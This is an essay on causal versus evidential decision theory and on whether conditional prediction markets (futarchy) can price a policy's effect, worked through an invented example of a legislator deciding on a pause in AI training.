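Gibbard and Harper took V to measure how welcome the news of an act would be and U to measure how well the act would serve the agent's goals. In the running example, the expected losses are 8.4 + *c* with a pause and 14 without one, so a pause is worthwhile if *c* is below 5.6.

Lewis published another version in 1981. He divided the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*, each a complete account of how the things an agent cares about depend on what the agent does. With K for a dependency hypothesis, his formula is

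U(A) = Σ P(K) u(K, A).

Alarm and no alarm can serve as simple dependency hypotheses. The legislator can't affect whether there has been an alarm, so she uses the same 20 percent chance of an alarm for both options. With a pause, her expected loss is again 8.4 + *c*.

This is the back-door formula with a loss term added. Hitchcock observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation* that probabilistic theories of causation and of rational choice both remove spurious correlations by carefully dividing up the possibilities and working within each part.

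The interventionist version uses Pearl's notation:

U(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) u(A, S).

All three causal formulas give the same result in the running example, and so does Menzies and Price's agent probability. The formulas' results can differ in unusual cases that break their background assumptions.

### The smoking lesion

The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Philosophers imagine a world where he was right and smoking itself is harmless. They often call the case the *smoking lesion*, because some versions use a brain lesion instead of a gene.

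Suppose that 20 percent of people have the gene. Half of them smoke, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. The risk of cancer is 50 percent with the gene and 5 percent without it, whether or not a person smokes. Then 37.1 percent of smokers and 10.2 percent of non-smokers develop cancer. These numbers are the same as in the running example, except that smoking has no effect.

Someone who would enjoy smoking but dreads cancer should abstain according to Jeffrey's formula, because smoking would be very bad news about their genes. According to the causal formulas, they should smoke, because their cancer risk is 14 percent whether or not they smoke. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice here. Lewis complained that the evidential theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news".

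A legislator who rejects a pause because it would be evidence that catastrophe is more likely makes the same mistake as the abstainer. Her mistake is more serious because she gives up a reduction in risk, not just a pleasure.

She might also refuse to look at the test result. Suppose *c* is 5. If she looks first, she will pause only after an alarm, for an expected loss of 11. If she doesn't look, Jeffrey's formula gives an expected loss of 10.2 for not pausing, so she would rather not look. A causal theorist who didn't look would pause, for an expected loss of 13.4, so she would choose to look. The encyclopedia cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

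### When the decider has seen the test result

The two theories agree once the legislator knows whether there has been an alarm, because a pause then gives her no further evidence about the danger.

| What she knows | Risk with and without a pause, evidential | Risk with and without a pause, causal | A pause is worthwhile if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the test | 22.3%, 10.2% | 8.4%, 14% | No value (evidential), 5.6 (causal) |
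| There was an alarm | 30%, 50% | 30%, 50% | 20 (both) |
| There was no alarm | 3%, 5% | 3%, 5% | 2 (both) |

The reversal in the first row misleads only people who don't know the result.

The people who decide on a pause usually know more about the reasons for it than the people who forecast it. This matters for evidential theorists too. Jeffrey's formula uses the decider's own probabilities, given everything the decider knows, so a senator doesn't have to use a forecaster's.

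FutureSearch put the risk of a billion-dollar disaster at 62 percent if Congress passes a pause and 8 percent if it doesn't. A senator can see whether a shock has happened. In the invented model that reproduces the forecast, if no shock has happened, the risk is 5.6 percent with a pause and 7.5 percent without one. A senator who follows evidential decision theory would therefore have no more reason than one who follows causal decision theory to treat the 62 percent as an argument against the law.

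The agreement depends on how much the senator knows. If she knows that something alarming happened but not how bad it was, the decision to pause could still be evidence of its severity.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that evidential theorists can reach the causal answer without seeing the hidden cause. In the smoking case, the gene most plausibly leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, and people can tell whether they have an urge. Those who feel it can infer that they probably have the gene. If the urge is as strong a sign of the gene as smoking is, their risk of cancer is 37.1 percent whether they smoke or not, so they may as well smoke. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*, after the urge.

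The legislator who noticed that she was leaning towards a pause reasoned in the same way. Noticing her leaning raised her estimate of the chance of an alarm to 71.4 percent, and she used that figure for both options.

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains the defence with a causal graph. The urge lies on the path from the gene to smoking:

smoking ← urge ← gene → cancer.

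Holding the urge fixed blocks this path, just as holding the gene fixed would. Vassend argues that sophisticated evidential theorists in effect adjust for confounders, though they often don't describe it that way.

Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* defends the evidential theory. According to Schwarz, Ahmed endorses the tickle defence in the smoking case. If that defence always worked, people could make sensible decisions using their own conditional probabilities, without any causal assumptions. Ahmed also argues against the causal theory. Weirich, who wrote both the encyclopedia entry and the review, replies that these objections rest on disputed assumptions, including one about series of choices. He argues that a decision rule should apply only to what the agent can do immediately. A legislature voting on a pause this year, for example, can't also cast next year's vote to keep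 it.

Against the tickle defence, Lewis and John Pollock pointed out that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't act on them. Paul Horwich added that a person may know what they want without knowing how their wants lead to their choice. Introspection is especially hard for a government, since its decision depends on many people who may not tell one another their reasons.

A choice can also carry information that the inclination behind it doesn't. Philosophers usually discuss this with *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the prediction, taking both boxes gives the person $1,000 more than taking only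 the closed one, but people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes a predictor that considers both a person's inclination and whether they will follow through on it, so the choice and the prediction remain correlated even after the person notices the inclination.

The same could happen to the legislator. Suppose that colleagues who have seen an alarming result press her harder before the vote. If she is leaning towards a pause, she has a 95 percent chance of voting for it when there was an alarm, and a 60 percent chance when there wasn't. Her leaning implies a 71.4 percent chance that there was an alarm. That chance rises to 79.8 percent given a vote for the pause and falls to 23.8 percent given a vote against. The evidential risks are then 24.6 percent with a pause and 15.7 percent without one, so a pause looks harmful again even though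 she has taken her leaning into account.

Extra knowledge can even create a misleading correlation. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, imagines a planet where two genes cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short. If he smokes, he probably has the smoking gene, which explains his height and makes the cancer gene less likely. Jeffrey's formula therefore gives him a reason to smoke, although he dislikes it and smoking does not protect anyone from cancer. His height is a collider, like the press coverage that made a pause look safer than it was.

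Howard Sobel objected more generally that even when evidential theorists reach the right answer, they don't reach it for the right reasons. A legislator who chooses a pause only because she has corrected for the fact that a pause is evidence of danger has missed the simpler reason, which is that a pause would make people safer.

### Conditioning on a pause or on the decision to pause

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour thought much of this debate was misplaced. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), they argued that the two sides could apply the same formula, Jeffrey's, to different events. An evidential theorist conditions on the act, and a causal theorist conditions on an intervention that brings the act about. When the two recommend different decisions, Meek and Glymour wrote, "they differ about whether an action is an intervention".

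For the running example, we can add the legislator's decision to the causal graph:

decision → pause ← alarm → catastrophe, and pause → catastrophe.

A standard assumption about causal graphs, the *causal Markov condition*, implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we have held fixed something they both affect. Nothing in the graph causes the decision, and it has no common cause with alarm. They do both affect the pause, but the legislator doesn't yet know whether there will be one. So her decision is no evidence of an alarm, and

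P(catastrophe | decision to pause) = P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = 8.4 percent.

The ordinary conditional probability P(catastrophe | pause) is still 22.3 percent. If alarm influences the decision too, we must add an arrow from alarm to the decision, which is then no longer an intervention. Meek and Glymour didn't say whether people should think of themselves as intervening. On their account, people who seem to disagree about rationality actually disagree about where the decision belongs in the graph.

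*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) extended the proposal to "exotic" cases involving crystal balls and time travellers. In his broader view, which he calls "causal decision metatheory", Hitchcock advises people facing a decision to use a causal model to make explicit both their assumptions and the question they are asking. This is good advice for a forecaster whose client wants "the risk given a pause".

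Meek and Glymour's shared formula also has problems in exotic cases. Stern points out that if an agent already has evidence about a decision's effects, the causal Markov condition doesn't make the decision independent of everything it can't affect. Suppose the legislator learns from a reliable source that AI companies will cut back their training next year. They are certain to do so if there is a pause. Without one, the chance of a cutback is 80 percent after an alarm and 10 percent otherwise. Suppose also that a voluntary cutback doesn't change the risk.

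If she decides to pause, the pause explains the cutback, and the chance of an alarm stays at 20 percent. If she decides not to pause, the cutback is evidence of an alarm, and the chance of one rises to 67 percent. Conditional on her decision, the risk is 8.4 percent with a pause and 35 percent without one, a difference of 26.6 points. But a pause removes only 14 points of risk when the chance of an alarm is 67 percent, and less when it is lower. The rest of the difference comes from evidence about the alarm, even though her decision is a perfect intervention.

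### Does a decider have to be free?

Real legislators often can't tell whether their decision is an intervention. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that Meek and Glymour's advice doesn't cover people in this position. An obvious remedy is to average the two readings. If C is the legislator's confidence that she is intervening, she would put the risk with a pause at

C × 8.4 + (1 − C) × 22.3,

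and the risk without one at C × 14 + (1 − C) × 10.2. She would favour a cost-free pause if she were at least 68 percent sure that she was intervening.

Stern (2016) rejects this average in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* because there are different ways of failing to intervene. In Stern's example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, while an obsession with Halloween leads children to colour their skin and to become outcasts at school. Moriah suspects that her intention comes from such an obsession, but she is sure it doesn't come from iron deficiency. The average would still count fatigue as a reason against the costume. Similarly, a legislator who suspects she is following the public mood about jobs, but knows that nobody has influenced her with test results, shouldn't count her vote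 as evidence of an alarm.

Stern's own rule replaces the act with the intention to perform it. The agent considers each causal hypothesis K, including hypotheses about where the intention came from, and weights them by how probable they are:

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(intention to do A, K).

This gives the same 68 percent threshold as the simple average if an alarm is the only thing that might be influencing the legislator. It gives the causal answer if she knows that alarms can't influence her, no matter how many other influences there are.

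The rule implies that a smoker who suspects that the gene is influencing their intention should take the bad news seriously and may have to abstain. Stern accepts this, although most philosophers on both sides think that smoking is rational. He argues that if the gene does influence the intention, choosing to smoke is a sign of cancer. A causal theorist can agree and still object that abstaining wouldn't remove the gene.

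Schwarz argues in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* that a decision theory shouldn't require interventions. An agent's character and circumstances might fully determine their choice, leaving no independent cause to serve as the intervention. The agent would then lack libertarian freedom, the ability to choose in a way that earlier causes don't settle, but would still have to decide. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and hardly anyone thinks they have libertarian freedom.

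An independent cause might also exist but have nothing to do with the agent's deliberation. In one of Schwarz's examples, random electromagnetic fluctuations in a person's muscles sometimes make them take one box. These fluctuations are technically interventions, but the person doesn't control them. If a legislator's finger slips onto the wrong voting button, the slip is an intervention on the pause in the same sense, but she didn't choose it.

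Schwarz also develops a problem that Stern had raised. Suppose the legislator is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On one, AI is very dangerous. Catastrophe has a 90 percent chance whatever she does, and so does her deciding to pause. On the other, both chances are 10 percent. Her decision and the catastrophe are independent on each hypothesis, so her decision meets Meek and Glymour's conditions. Yet deciding to pause is evidence for the more dangerous hypothesis, and her probability of catastrophe rises from 50 percent to

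0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent.

Her decision is again bad news about the chances, even though nothing else influences it. Stern and Schwarz both avoid this problem by weighting each hypothesis by its probability before the decision, which keeps the figure at 50 percent. Schwarz adds that if we do this and describe the hypotheses in enough detail, we no longer need the do() operator. The calculation then follows Lewis's formula, and a similar one by Brian Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

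In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern considers saving Meek and Glymour's claim by counting a choice as genuine only when the existing chances don't favour any option. The chance of deciding to pause then couldn't be 90 percent on one hypothesis and 10 percent on the other. Stern finds this view attractive but doesn't commit to it. Most votes in a legislature probably wouldn't count as genuine choices on this view, because party and conviction make some outcomes much more likely than others.

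A forecaster can use Pearl's do() without assuming that anyone freely decides to pause, because it can be read as a way of supposing that a pause happens. Even if a legislator was bound to vote as she did, this supposition still separates the effects of a pause from what the pause would be evidence of.

### Two governments that think alike

The theories still conflict when one government's decision is evidence of another's. Suppose two similar governments have seen the same test results and must decide at the same time, without communicating, whether to pause. The risk of catastrophe is 14 percent if neither pauses, 11 percent if one does, and 8 percent if both do. If a government pauses, that adds 4 points to its own expected loss. One government's expected losses are as follows.

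| | The other pauses | The other doesn't pause |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 8 + 4 = 12 | 11 + 4 = 15 |
| It doesn't pause | 11 | 14 |

Pausing leaves this government a point worse off whatever the other government does, but both would be better off if both paused than if neither did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and Lewis (1979) showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The other government takes the place of the predictor, because its decision is a sign of what this one will do.

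Suppose this government thinks the other government has an 80 percent chance of pausing if it pauses itself, and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. Jeffrey's formula gives an expected loss of 12.6 for pausing and 13.1 for not pausing, so an evidential theorist would pause. A causal theorist uses the same chance for both options. If that chance is 50 percent, the expected loss is 13.5 for pausing and 12.5 for not pausing. Pausing is one point worse whatever the chance is, so a causal theorist would not pause.

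The theories can disagree even if the governments aren't very similar. Lewis averaged the probability that the other party will decide as the agent does if the agent cooperates and the probability that it will do so if the agent doesn't. The evidential theorist cooperates when this average is above (1 + r) / 2, where r is the gain from not cooperating divided by the gain from the other's cooperation. For the two governments, r is 1/3 and the threshold is 67 percent. The 80 and 30 percent above imply 80 and 70 percent chances of deciding alike, which average 75 percent. If the drawbacks of a pause amounted to 3.1 points instead of 4, the threshold would fall to about 52 percent. Both theorists would pause if the drawbacks were below 3 points, and neither would if they were above 6.

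A government that pauses will probably find that the other has paused too. The evidential theorist counts this as a reason to pause. The causal theorist accepts the prediction but holds that a government should count only what its own pause would change, which doesn't include the other government's decision. Lewis, who took the causal side, held that the similarity between the two parties makes no difference, even if they are certain to decide alike.

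Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had underrated his own example. If a person has an exact double elsewhere in the universe, then throwing a stone here ensures that the double throws one there. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and considered it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". Two governments are far from exact doubles, so neither can guarantee what the other does. Applying this reasoning to them therefore requires probabilities, which Jeffrey's formula allows.

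The tickle defence removes only part of this correlation. If both governments paused because of the same test result, each could look at the result and learn nothing more about the other from its own decision. But if they reason alike, an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the other. The forum post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* makes this point about playing against a copy of oneself, where a player's choice is still evidence about the copy's choice even after accounting for the player's reasons.

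Governments that can watch each other also have causal reasons to cooperate. One government's pause may persuade the other to follow, and a treaty with inspections can make each pause depend on the other. Irving's proposal, in which a company pauses and resumes if its rivals don't follow, relies on this kind of influence. A causal theorist can also approve of building a reputation for cooperating, since other countries respond to reputations. The philosophical dispute therefore matters most for decisions the other side can't see, such as whether to run a secret project in breach of a treaty.

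### Choosing, insuring and preparing

An insurer that learns a pause has begun, but not the test result, needs the evidential figure. To break even on $1,000 of cover against a disaster that kills a million people, it has to charge $223. If it charged $84 because an imposed pause would carry a risk of 8.4 percent, it would collect $117,600 across the 1,400 worlds with a pause and pay out $312,000. The insurer isn't deciding whether there should be a pause, so it only needs to know how often disasters happen where there is one. The same is true of a charity planning for the years after a pause, or a foreign government reading about one in the news.

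Someone choosing a policy on causal grounds needs the interventional probabilities for each option. If they have seen the test result, both readings give these figures. An evidential decision theorist in government would use the government's own conditional probabilities, which take into account its information and leanings. Some critics say that betting markets on policies go wrong by giving decision-makers conditional probabilities that reflect what traders know rather than what the decision-makers know.

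A government may need both readings. Ministers who haven't seen the test result should compare the interventional risks, 8.4 and 14 percent, when they decide whether to pause. If they pause, hospitals that know only about the pause should prepare for the evidential risk of 22.3 percent.

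## Can betting markets price the effect of a policy?

An exchange could sell a contract that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe follows a pause. If governments never paused, the exchange would cancel the bets and return everyone's money. This arrangement is called a *conditional market*. A trader who pays x dollars for the contract expects to gain

P(pause) × (P(catastrophe | pause) − x),

so the break-even price is P(catastrophe | pause), however unlikely a pause is. In the running example, traders who haven't seen the test result would pay 22.3 cents for this contract and 10.2 cents for the matching contract on no pause.

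The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that decision-makers compare pairs of prices like these. A company's board, for example, could check whether traders expect a higher share price if it dismisses the chief executive or if it doesn't. Hanson later called the political version *futarchy*. Citizens would vote on how to measure national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy whenever traders expected more welfare with it than without it. A futarchy that relied only on the two prices above would reject the pause, even though the pause would cut the risk by 40 percent.

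Supporters often overlook this problem. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) uses a Maine election to argue for conditional markets. After news of a scandal, the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary rose from 9 to 96 percent, and the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54 to 63 percent. Dividing the 9-point rise in the party's chance by the 0.87 rise in the probability of withdrawal suggests that his candidacy was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances mainly through his withdrawal. According to Marginal Revolution, conditional contracts would give a cleaner estimate, "which is exactly what a decision maker needs."

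But a refund doesn't remove the candidate's reasons for staying or leaving. If he is more likely to stay when his polling is good, traders will pay more for the contract conditional on his staying, and the party will underestimate the benefit of replacing him.

### Decision selection bias

Hanson recognised this problem early and calls it *decision selection bias*. In his 2002 lecture slides, *Conditional Markets*, he traces it to decision-makers who use information that traders lack, and links it to Newcomb's problem. His example is a board that knows more than the market about its chief executive. A simplified version has two equally likely cases.

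| | Share price if the board keeps the chief executive | Share price if it dismisses them | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $120 | $110 | Keeps |
| Case 2 | $60 | $90 | Dismisses |

Traders don't know which case is real. Given what they know, the average share price would be $90 if the board kept the chief executive and $100 if it didn't, so dismissal is better. But the board keeps the chief executive only in case 1, so traders will pay $120 a share on the condition that the chief executive stays and only $90 on the condition that the chief executive is dismissed. The prices therefore make keeping the chief executive look better.

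Hanson designed his example as a worst case. In his Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, he calls the problem "rare overall", because the biased comparison usually still favours the right option. The running example is an exception because governments pause mainly after an alarm, and an alarm raises the risk by more than a pause reduces it.

The bias can also arise when nobody has private information. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines an election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in which voters fear a North Korean nuclear attack. The example has seven equally likely states of the world, and in two of them an attack happens whoever wins. Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The probability of an attack is therefore 33 percent conditional on a Clinton win and 25 percent conditional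 on a Bush win, although the election result has no effect on whether an attack happens. The confounder is whether rebels overthrow North Korea's leader, which is settled after traders set the prices and before the election.

Anders_H considered running separate markets for each state of the confounder and combining the prices with the back-door formula. But with two candidates and ten yes-or-no confounders, this would require 2,048 conditional markets, and the exchange would cancel all but one. A commenter replied that some causal graphs need far fewer markets. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld restated the objection in terms of decision theory, arguing that futarchy implements evidential decision theory.

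*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, discusses a market from 2022. Its forecasters gave an 18 percent chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the implied chance without a declaration was 5.4 percent. A no-fly zone could lead to fighting between NATO and Russian aircraft, which could then escalate. But a declaration would also suggest that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and might take other risks. Dynomight thought the first explanation was probably right but pointed out that the second could produce the same prices.

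### The bent coin

A futarchy could try to avoid these confounders by promising to always follow the prices. In 2025, Dynomight used the example of a bent coin to argue that the prices would still be biased.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The coin is equally likely to have a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance of landing heads, so the overall chance is 40 percent. If the toss is certain to go ahead, the contract is worth 40 cents.

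Now suppose the seller first scans the coin, then cancels and refunds the bet unless the chance of heads is at least 50 percent. A buyer who pays 50 cents can't lose money on average, because they either get a refund or hold a bet on a coin that lands heads at least half the time. In this example, the bet goes ahead only with the 60 percent coin, so the buyer breaks even at 60 cents.

Writing b for the coin's true chance of heads, the break-even price is the average of b over the cases where the bet goes ahead:

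E[b | b ≥ 0.5].

Dynomight gives a different formula, E[max(b, 0.5)], which comes to 55 cents here. A buyer who pays 50 cents gets back this amount on average, including refunds.

A market can take the place of the scanner. Suppose the bet goes ahead only if the contract's closing price is above 50 cents, and that this happens 80 percent of the time with the better coin and 20 percent of the time with the worse one. When the bet goes ahead, there is an 80 percent chance that the coin is the better one. The buyer then breaks even at

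0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 cents.

This is less than with a perfect scanner but still well above 40 cents. The buyer pays extra because other traders may know more, and their bids help determine whether the bet counts.

### Two coins on Manifold

In Dynomight's next example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. When the markets close, the organiser tosses the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

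Coin A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect somebody to discover, before the market closes, whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will toss it, and its buyers will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser won't toss it, and its buyers will get their money back.

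Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, analyses this case with a decision tree, which includes a chance α that the organiser tosses the wrong coin even after everyone knows what coin B is. A buyer of coin B breaks even at

0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α).

Without such mistakes, the price is $1. If α is 50 percent, the choice of coin no longer depends on what people discover, and the price falls to the unbiased 59 cents.

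Bolton Bailey ran the experiment in 2025 on Manifold, a play-money betting site. Traders bid coin B up to about 90 percent, which is the break-even price if α is about 14 percent. Another user opened more markets based on the first ones to try to correct the discrepancy, but it remained.

Under the rules, coin B's nature was to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. Once traders knew it, the prices matched each coin's chance of heads, so the market could choose the better coin. The early price of coin B was a bad estimate of its chance of heads, but it didn't lead to a bad choice. The chosen coin has an 83.6 percent chance of landing heads, because the organiser tosses coin B if it always lands heads and coin A otherwise.

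Dynomight then described a version in which the wrong choice is possible. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market immediately, a 2 reveals coin B's nature, and any other number does nothing. The market is therefore as likely to end before the discovery as after it. If coin B has the higher price until then, its buyers break even at

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74 cents.

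Coin B's price is above coin A's 60 cents, so if the market ends first, the organiser tosses coin B, even though it is less likely to land heads. The difference in probability is only one percentage point here, but by the same calculation coin B would still have the higher price if its chance of landing heads were 43 percent.

### Price, information, decision

Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both of Dynomight's coin markets. He replies that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then appears, and somebody afterwards uses that information to decide. He thinks a real futarchy could usually avoid this sequence.

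His main remedies are to let people with the decision-makers' information trade and to announce the decision just before making it. In the running example, officials who had seen an alarming result could buy contracts until the prices reached 30 cents with a pause and 50 cents without one. If the result were reassuring, they could sell until the prices reached 3 and 5 cents. Either way, the prices would show that a pause reduces the risk.

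The government could also be required to follow the market prices at a fixed time. If nobody who trades knows the test result, the decision then can't depend on it, so traders have no reason to treat a pause as a sign of an alarm. Their beliefs then imply prices of 8.4 and 14 cents.

If the timing of the decision is uncertain, Hanson suggests holding a market before each possible decision time and including waiting as an option. For a pause, traders could compare acting today with waiting for next month's test. In the coin example, waiting until coin B's nature is known is worth 83.6 cents, if the organiser can be sure of waiting that long.

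Several readers defended futarchy on other grounds. They argued that a government doesn't need accurate prices as long as the best option has the best price. One commenter pointed out that traders can count on a refund only while their option is losing. Someone who accidentally bids a 40 percent coin up to 51 cents just before the close, and so causes the toss, should sell at once. Traders therefore shouldn't push an option into first place unless they believe it belongs there.

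Dynomight agreed that the last bidder has a reason to be honest but worried that everyone would wait until the last moment to bid. The defence also fails when new information might arrive before the decision. In the version with daily draws, a trader who buys coin B at 65 cents, putting it ahead of coin A, loses 6 cents on average if the market ends first and gains 20.65 cents on average if the discovery comes first. The two are equally likely, so the trader's average profit is about 7 cents even though coin B is worse. The ranking is more reliable when the decision immediately follows the last trades, as Hanson recommends.

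In another Manifold experiment, traders chose moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors. They won 4–3 against a player who could bet in the same markets. But random play would win such a match half the time, so the result is very weak evidence that futarchy works.

### Can a market create its own confounder?

In January 2026, a critic argued that letting the market decide leaves a bias that Hanson's remedies don't remove. The critic imagined a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. The statue is a waste of money, but traders believe a market would approve it only in good economic times.

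Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, national welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad, and the statue reduces it by 5. Traders put the probability of approval at 80 percent in good times and 20 percent in bad. Expected welfare is then 85 given approval and 60 given rejection, so the market prices lead to approval. But average welfare would be 70 if the statue were imposed regardless of the times, and 75 if it were always prevented.

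The same reasoning can make a useful bailout look harmful, because governments rescue banks when the economy is in trouble. A pause is more like the bailout than the statue, because traders may believe that a market would approve one only when AI was very dangerous.

According to the critic, informed traders benefit from such beliefs. Someone with bad news about the economy can concentrate their money on the contract likely to count in bad times, instead of tying up half of it in bets that the exchange will cancel. The critic called futarchy parasitic on the organisation it governs, because the organisation pays for the statue while traders profit from betting on the economy.

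However, the critic's model assumes the link between approval and good times instead of deriving it from how people trade. If the market approved the statue whenever somebody proposed it, traders could learn nothing about the economy from approval. Traders who noticed this would value approval at 70. They might still value rejection at 60 if they believed that a market would reject the statue only in a crisis. Because the market always approves, the exchange always refunds bets conditional on rejection, so nobody loses money on this mistaken belief and the market keeps approving statues. This weaker version of the argument seems right to me only where the option the market rejects is never carried out, which is a reason to carry it out occasionally.

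### Why every option needs a chance

Changing what the contracts pay doesn't solve the problem. Dynomight offered a proof of this for a market that cancels all bets if the closing price is below some cutoff c. In the proof, x is the price a trader pays, y is the closing price, z is the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and f(x, y, z) is the payout. The payout can follow any rule, except that f must equal x when y is below c, because the trader then gets a refund.

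Suppose two traders both see a 50 percent chance that the market will cancel their bets. They also agree on the probability of every closing price and outcome if it doesn't, including a 60 percent chance of heads. If the market does cancel, one puts the chance of heads at 40 percent and the other at 10 percent, so their overall estimates are 50 and 35 percent. But any payout rule gives them the same expected return, because they disagree only about cases in which they get their money back. They will pay the same price, so no one can infer both of their overall estimates from it.

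The first version of the proof required the traders to agree only on the average outcome when the bets count. A reader, Baram Sosis, pointed out that they must agree on the whole distribution of outcomes. Another reader objected that a futarchy has a second market, which pays out whenever the first one gives refunds. But the second market is about the other option, so neither market rewards anyone for knowing what a pause would have done in the worlds without one.

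Chen, Kash and other computer scientists had already found a closely related result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, which studies markets that pay experts for improving on the previous forecast. They call a market strictly proper if experts maximise their expected payment for a forecast only by stating their true beliefs. They prove that a payment rule can make a market strictly proper if and only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are.

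Without that chance, an expert can earn more by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast is 67 percent for solar and 40 percent for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 33 percent. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind and the expert will earn nothing, because the report improved only the solar forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance at all, the company will choose solar, the worse investment, and pay the expert for correcting the solar forecast.

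The remedy is to choose an option by lottery and divide each payment to the experts by the probability that the lottery would choose that option. Forecasts about an option with a 10 percent chance then pay ten times as much if it is chosen, so experts expect the same reward for accuracy about every option. Statisticians use the same weighting to correct hospital data for how doctors choose treatments.

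The lottery can favour the option with the better forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the lottery's exact probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero. But as an option's probability approaches zero, the payments the organiser might owe grow without limit. The organiser must also sometimes choose an option that everyone thinks is worse. Chen and colleagues admit that a hiring manager's promise to do this is "simply not credible behavior".

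Under some other rules, the final decision needn't be random. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a setting where people report at the same time, without seeing one another's reports. Their uncertainty about what the others will report can replace the lottery. A public market doesn't have this uncertainty, because everyone can see the latest price.

### Cheaper lotteries

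Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on any number from 1 to 19, the exchange refunds all bets and the decision-maker can choose freely, using the prices if they like. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin toss settles the decision. In the running example, traders would then pay 8.4 cents for the contract on a pause and 14 cents for the one on no pause, because an alarm affects neither the die nor the coin.

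In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 percent of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He thinks this would do less harm than adopting some changes at random. A commenter asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself.

The running example suggests that they would, at least if the government knows more than the traders. Governments want a pause in 1,400 of the 10,000 worlds, and the lottery would stop 70 of those pauses. The risk is 22.3 percent where the pause goes ahead. Adding the 70 worlds to the 8,600 that had no pause anyway raises the risk given no pause only from 10.2 to 10.4 percent, so a pause still looks harmful. But bets that count only in the 70 worlds would show a risk of 37.1 percent. The difference between 37.1 and 22.3 percent is the true effect of a pause in the worlds where governments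 want one.

The lottery would also cause about 10 more catastrophes per 10,000 worlds. If each catastrophe kills a million people, the expected number of additional deaths is about 1,000 per world.

Lotteries can also make manipulation cheap. The January 2026 critic imagines a government that lets bets count 1 percent of the time and otherwise follows the prices about 80 percent of the time. A contractor who bids up its own proposal loses its bets 0.5 percent of the time but wins the contract 79 percent of the time, so it could afford to risk about 158 times the contract's value. An AI company that expected a pause to cost it billions could do the same. Hanson argues that manipulation has no effect if other traders know how strongly somebody wants to move the price, but here those traders would have to tie up large sums for a 0.5 percent chance of a profit. One commenter suggested letting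 them post collateral that pays out only if the lottery makes their bets count, which would cost about half a cent per dollar.

### What is left for a pause

A government would have to promise to follow the result of a die roll, even if that meant imposing a two-year halt on AI training or cancelling one after an alarm. Few traders would believe the promise. A halt chosen by a die roll might also have little public support and weak enforcement, in which case the price would reflect a less effective policy than one Congress had chosen.

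Outsiders can't promise a random decision on the government's behalf. In the discussion under *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a commenter who worries about being sued by Apple points out that they can't commit Apple to a random decision. A charity that wants to know what a pause would do can't commit Congress to one either.

Hanson has also proposed election markets that count only if the vote is almost tied, because the result is then nearly random. A similar market could cover a pause bill that passes or fails by one or two votes. Dynomight warns that a close result can change what happens next, for example by provoking riots. As with a legislator's missed vote, the prices would also estimate a pause's effect only in situations that produce close votes.

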